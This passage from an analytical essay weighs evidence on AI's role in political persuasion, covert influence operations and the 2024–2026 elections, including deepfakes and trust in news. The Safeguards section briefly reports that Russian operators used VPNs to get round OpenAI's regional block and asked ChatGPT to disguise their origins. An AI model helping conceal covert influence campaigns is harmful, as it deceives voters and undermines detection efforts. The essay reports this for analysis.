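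The persistence figure comes from another study, the one-month follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, which measured average movement on a 100-point scale rather than the share of people on each side. Combining the two numbers is therefore only a rough approximation. The result is similar with Chen and colleagues' own follow-up, where support was still about 5 points higher after five weeks, which would mean 500 people instead of 544.

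If 0.1% of people take part, the total falls to 54. If 10% do, it rises to 5,440, which is still only about half a percent of those who received the offer. Making the chatbot twice as persuasive would double these numbers, whereas participation could plausibly vary a hundredfold.

A stranger's advertisement seems unlikely to get 10% of people to discuss politics with a chatbot, but a company whose chatbot they already use every day might manage it. The calculation also leaves out opponents arguing back, which would lower the total, and people passing their new opinion on to friends, which would raise it.

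### Safeguards

The most direct safeguard is for models to refuse to help, but this is difficult when a request looks ordinary. Many requests in these operations were of a kind that honest freelancers also make, such as polishing an article or writing to an editor. Chen, Kalla and Le found that models rarely refuse requests for open political advocacy. OpenAI blocks access from Russia, but the operators of both Russian campaigns got around this with VPNs, which hide a user's location.

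There is little evidence that labeling AI as AI makes it less persuasive. In one of their experiments, Chen and colleagues randomly assigned people to chat with a bot that identified itself as an AI or with one that claimed to be human. The two were equally persuasive, immediately and five weeks later. Chen and colleagues cite several other studies that also found labels made little difference.

Labels may still be useful, because telling people they are talking to a machine makes the influence less covert, even if they are just as likely to change their minds. A warning about political bias, like the one DiGiuseppe and Robison tested, may protect them more. But a covert operator won't include either notice, so a platform or an opponent would have to detect the AI first.

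Influence operations are getting harder to detect from their text alone. Before DC Weekly adopted AI, Wack and colleagues could trace every story to the original it was copied from. Afterwards, searches for snippets of text found nothing, so they had to match stories by their facts, quotations and images. OpenAI spotted some of the Burke Institute's origins through a clumsy phrase, "the Svetofor coalition", which uses the Russian word for "traffic light" to describe a German government. A good language model wouldn't make that mistake, and the operators had asked ChatGPT to hide signs that they were Russian.

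Account information can be more revealing. One of the fake Iranian journalists claimed to be an American freelancer, but Instagram's transparency page showed that the account was based in Iran, and X's showed a connection through a West Asian version of its Android app, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). An editor could have checked this in a minute without judging whether AI had written the article.

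Exposing an influence operation doesn't necessarily stop it for long. Within months of the BBC's report on DC Weekly in December 2023, several similar sites appeared that posed as news outlets from other American cities.

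## Elections from 2024 to 2026 and trust in information

Nearly half of the world's population had the chance to vote in national elections in 2023 and 2024, and many experts expected AI to do visible damage. In January 2024, the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term global risk and warned that AI was amplifying it. Simon and Altay collected other predictions, including one of a "tech-enabled Armageddon". In a survey of AI researchers, 79% were significantly or extremely concerned about large-scale manipulation of public opinion.

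By early 2025, most journalists and experts who had followed the elections thought AI had mattered less than they had expected. That judgement relies heavily on a few counts of AI content, all of them incomplete.

### What researchers counted in 2024

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections. They report in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* that 39 of the cases involved no intent to deceive. Many of these were ordinary campaigning, such as a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly using a clone of his own voice to read typed messages to voters. The other 39 cases were deceptive, including four financial scams. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making similar content without AI, for instance by hiring a voice actor or video editor, would have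 cost no more than a few hundred dollars in any case.

This argument is good for a single fake but weaker for a campaign that wants a thousand, because a few hundred dollars each adds up. The database also covers only known uses, so it omits any fake that nobody recognised as AI. It also wrongly includes one "AI" video that turned out to feature a hired actor. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that a worldwide total of 78 could mean that many entries are missing, although a similar list from the German Marshall Fund had only 133.

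Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, confirmed 16 viral cases of AI-generated content in the UK general election and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined, according to the IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections*. The institute described the volume in the US presidential race as "far higher – albeit still relatively moderate", according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*.

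In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*, a January 2025 submission to a parliamentary committee, Stockwell reports that the institute found no conclusive evidence that AI content meaningfully affected any 2024 election result. Stockwell's main explanation is that there was little AI content compared with false statements from politicians and influencers. The people who consumed deepfakes also often already agreed with them.

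In the UK, the team monitored publicly available reports of AI use. This method should catch a fake that journalists wrote about, but could easily miss one that circulated in private groups. UK Election Analysis' *The threat to democracy that wasn't* acknowledges the same problem with its own data. A count of viral cases also leaves out fakes that each reached few people, even if hundreds of them together reached as many people as one viral fake.

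Meta reported that less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms during the 2024 elections was AI-generated. Fact-checkers choose which posts to examine, and they can only count the AI content they recognise. The figure is also a share of items, so it doesn't measure how many people saw them. Meta has an interest in a low number, but other organisations also found low shares. AI content made up 1.35% of 1,695 fact-checks by Logically Facts, 1.9% of fact-checked content in Bangladesh by one estimate, and about 6% of the examples that the News Literacy Project collected in the US.

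In a study of WhatsApp in India, fewer than two dozen of 1,858 viral messages contained AI-generated content. The study is especially useful because it covers private messaging, which public counts usually miss.

These teams used different methods and all got low numbers, so AI content was very probably a small part of the misinformation that people noticed in 2024. The counts are much less informative about text, because an AI-written comment from a fake account looks like any other comment and most of these methods would miss it.

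### Three disputed cases

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, a fake audio clip went viral in which the pro-European candidate Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss rigging the vote. His party lost to Robert Fico's, which is friendlier to Russia. Some commentators called it the first election swung by a deepfake, though nobody has shown that the clip changed the result. Simon and Altay think that distrust of institutions and existing pro-Russian sentiment probably explain both Fico's victory and the clip's popularity. Their explanation is plausible, but it doesn't rule out that the clip swayed some voters in the last two days.

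In January 2024, a robocall in an AI-cloned version of Joe Biden's voice told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the Democratic primary. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that a New Orleans street magician, hired by a political consultant, made the audio in 20 minutes for $1. The Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant $6 million, and a jury later acquitted him of criminal charges. The effect on turnout is unknown. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the trick depended on people believing that the president had personally phoned to ask them not to vote, and that a human impersonator could have recorded the same message.

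Romania's case is much more serious, but AI's role is less clear. In December 2024, the Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election, which the little-known far-right candidate Călin Georgescu had unexpectedly won. Declassified intelligence documents described a coordinated TikTok campaign involving thousands of accounts and paid influencers. The court's ruling mentioned the opaque use of AI, but the published evidence was mainly about coordination and undeclared money. The court ruled that the election campaign had been unfair, but it didn't establish how many votes the TikTok campaign changed or how many of those changes were due to AI.

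### How much the quiet of 2024 proves

Simon and Altay think AI is unlikely to have outsized effects on future elections either. Besides the general argument about limited attention and demand, they cite evidence that campaigns rarely change many votes by any method. A review of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising had no effect, on average, on whom Americans chose in general elections. In another experiment, about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, and the researchers found only small effects on turnout. If conventional ads achieve so little, ads made with AI probably won't achieve much more.

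Simon and Altay also argue that if AI content had swayed large numbers of voters, there would be clearer traces, such as large gaps between polls and results. The lack of such traces is decent evidence against a huge effect. But polls often miss by a few points anyway, so AI could shift a close race by half a point without anyone noticing. Simon and Altay similarly say the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects but not subtle ones, and that researchers need much better data before drawing firm conclusions.

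The main reply to the sceptics is that exposure to AI content is poorly measured. Independent researchers are losing access to platforms' data, so they often can't tell who saw what. There may be even less information about 2025. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* reports that there are no comprehensive data on that year's election deepfakes because news coverage declined. A count based on news reports will fall when journalists lose interest, even if the number of fakes is rising.

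The technology is also changing. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, warn against mistaking the relative calm of 2024 for stability. Stockwell (2025), in *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots*, describes how AI was misused in 2025 elections to reduce turnout and to spread more sophisticated fakes that were harder to debunk. These examples show that the threat is developing, but not that it has started to change election results.

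Caution among campaigns may also explain the calm, which would be less reassuring. Daepp and colleagues interviewed Indian influencers and political consultants, among others, for a 2025 paper also called *Generative Propaganda*. The interviewees often made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote their own side, because deceptive attacks carried legal and reputational risks. If campaigns were holding back mainly for this reason, they could start using AI much more as soon as it seemed safe or normal.

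### The 2026 midterms

US political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 election cycle, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads.

The increase looks dramatic partly because the starting point was tiny. The two figures imply that campaigns spent no more than about $62,000 on AI-generated ads in the 2024 cycle, when they spent $1.35 billion on Google and Meta ads overall. That seems suspiciously low, and some of the growth may reflect better identification of AI ads. The 2026 total is also modest for American politics, at a little over 1% of the more than $15 billion spent on the whole 2024 cycle.

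Still, the midterms weaken one of the sceptics' arguments. Simon and Altay reasoned that AI couldn't have had much effect in 2024 partly because campaigns rarely used it for persuasion, which is no longer true in the US. The argument that distribution is the bottleneck held up better, since campaigns still had to pay $187 million to get these ads in front of people.

Before the vote, Brumfiel (2026) reported in *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere* that many candidates were using AI to improve their own image and make their opponents look bad, but that the effect on turnout was uncertain. In November, NPR reported in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) that the ads hadn't swayed voters. It cited Republican strategists who said, after heavy losses, that campaigns were still learning how to use AI. It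 also noted that James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won his Senate race in Texas.

Neither the strategists' comments nor Talarico's victory measures the ads' effect. The deepfakes might have reduced his margin, or they might have annoyed enough people to help him. Comparing winners and losers nationwide wouldn't show the effect either, because most of the AI ads came from the Republican side in a bad year for Republicans. Any effect of the ads is hard to separate from everything else voters disliked about the party.

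Measuring the effect properly would take a randomised experiment that also tested a conventional ad with the same message. *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that consumers were more likely to prefer human-made ads, but people can dislike an attack ad and still think less of its target afterwards.

I therefore take NPR's headline to mean that there is no sign the ads swayed many voters. Earlier research on political advertising would lead us to expect roughly that, but the ads could still have mattered in a few close races.

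The $187 million is a total of campaign ad spending, not spending on covert manipulation. A campaign that puts its name on an ad lets viewers know who is trying to persuade them. The Iranian operation with invented journalists hid who was behind it, and such an operation wouldn't normally be counted in campaign ad spending.

An openly sponsored ad can still be deceptive. If a campaign runs a realistic deepfake of an opponent, viewers may know who paid for it and still believe the opponent said those words. Other uses are much less deceptive. In Indonesia's 2024 election, Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of human rights abuses, used AI-generated cartoon avatars to look likable. There are good reasons to object to that, but nobody would mistake a cartoon for a recording. The American total doesn't separate realistic deepfakes from obvious cartoons, so it can't show how much of the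 money was spent on deceiving people.

### Trust in information

Fakes may also erode trust in true information. In a survey of eight countries, 84% of people were concerned about the use of AI to create fake content. The Integrity Institute's *Don't Let Generative AI Distract Us from the Real Election Risks* cites a 2024 survey in which 47% of US voters said they sometimes saw what they thought was AI-generated election content.

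These surveys can't show how many fakes people encountered or whether the fakes fooled them. The 47% figure measures suspicion, so it includes people who wrongly suspected real images and leaves out people who believed a fake. People also tend to think others are more gullible than they are, so someone may worry about AI without feeling less sure of their own judgement.

Media coverage could be causing some of the worry about AI in elections. In a study of the 2024 US election, people who consumed more news about AI were more concerned about its role in election information. But people who were already worried could also have sought out more of this news. Either way, someone can be very worried about AI and still trust the newspaper they read.

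Experiments provide better evidence about trust, but few exist. Simon and Altay describe a small German study in which seeing a deepfake made people rate all types of media as less credible, even after the researchers told them it was fake. However, participants saw only one short deepfake and the researchers didn't follow up, so the effect may have been brief.

In two experiments published in 2022, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow found that warning people about deepfakes didn't help them spot manipulated videos but did make them more likely to think that real videos were fake. Such warnings do more harm than good if most of the political videos people see are real.

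Too much doubt may already be a bigger problem than too little. A meta-analysis covering more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries found that people are generally good at telling true news from false, but tend to be too sceptical of true news. A general warning that anything might be fake could deepen that scepticism. More specific messages may have different effects. Simon and Altay cite evidence that coverage presenting misinformation as a social media problem lowers trust in news on social media but raises trust in print news.

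The liar's dividend depends on doubt about whether images and recordings are real. In August 2024, Donald Trump falsely claimed that AI had been used to fake the crowd in a photograph of a Kamala Harris rally. The Atlantic Council (2024) pointed out that thousands of people had seen the crowd and journalists had taken their own pictures. The claim was easy to disprove, but that doesn't show how many of Trump's supporters believed it.

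Innocent people can suffer from the same confusion. Stockwell describes a British candidate in 2024 whose profile picture looked AI-edited. People wrongly concluded that the candidate was fake and sent him abuse.

The best experimental evidence on the liar's dividend comes from Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, who ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Participants read about real political scandals and hypothetical responses from the politicians. Falsely calling the story misinformation preserved more support than apologising or staying silent. The tactic worked against written reports but mostly failed against video, and it didn't reduce general trust in the media.

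The video result is reassuring because liars can most plausibly blame AI when the evidence against them is a recording. But the researchers ran these experiments before realistic AI video was widely available, when people had better reason to believe what they saw, so the excuse may work better now. As of mid-2025, Simon and Altay knew of no systematic research showing that it had reshaped a major political story.

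They also expect people to respond to fakes by relying more on sources they already trust. A poor-quality phone video can be convincing if the BBC vouches for it. If they're right, established news organisations may lose little. An unknown person with genuine footage, such as a voter who films someone stuffing a ballot box, would find it harder to be believed without a newsroom's help.
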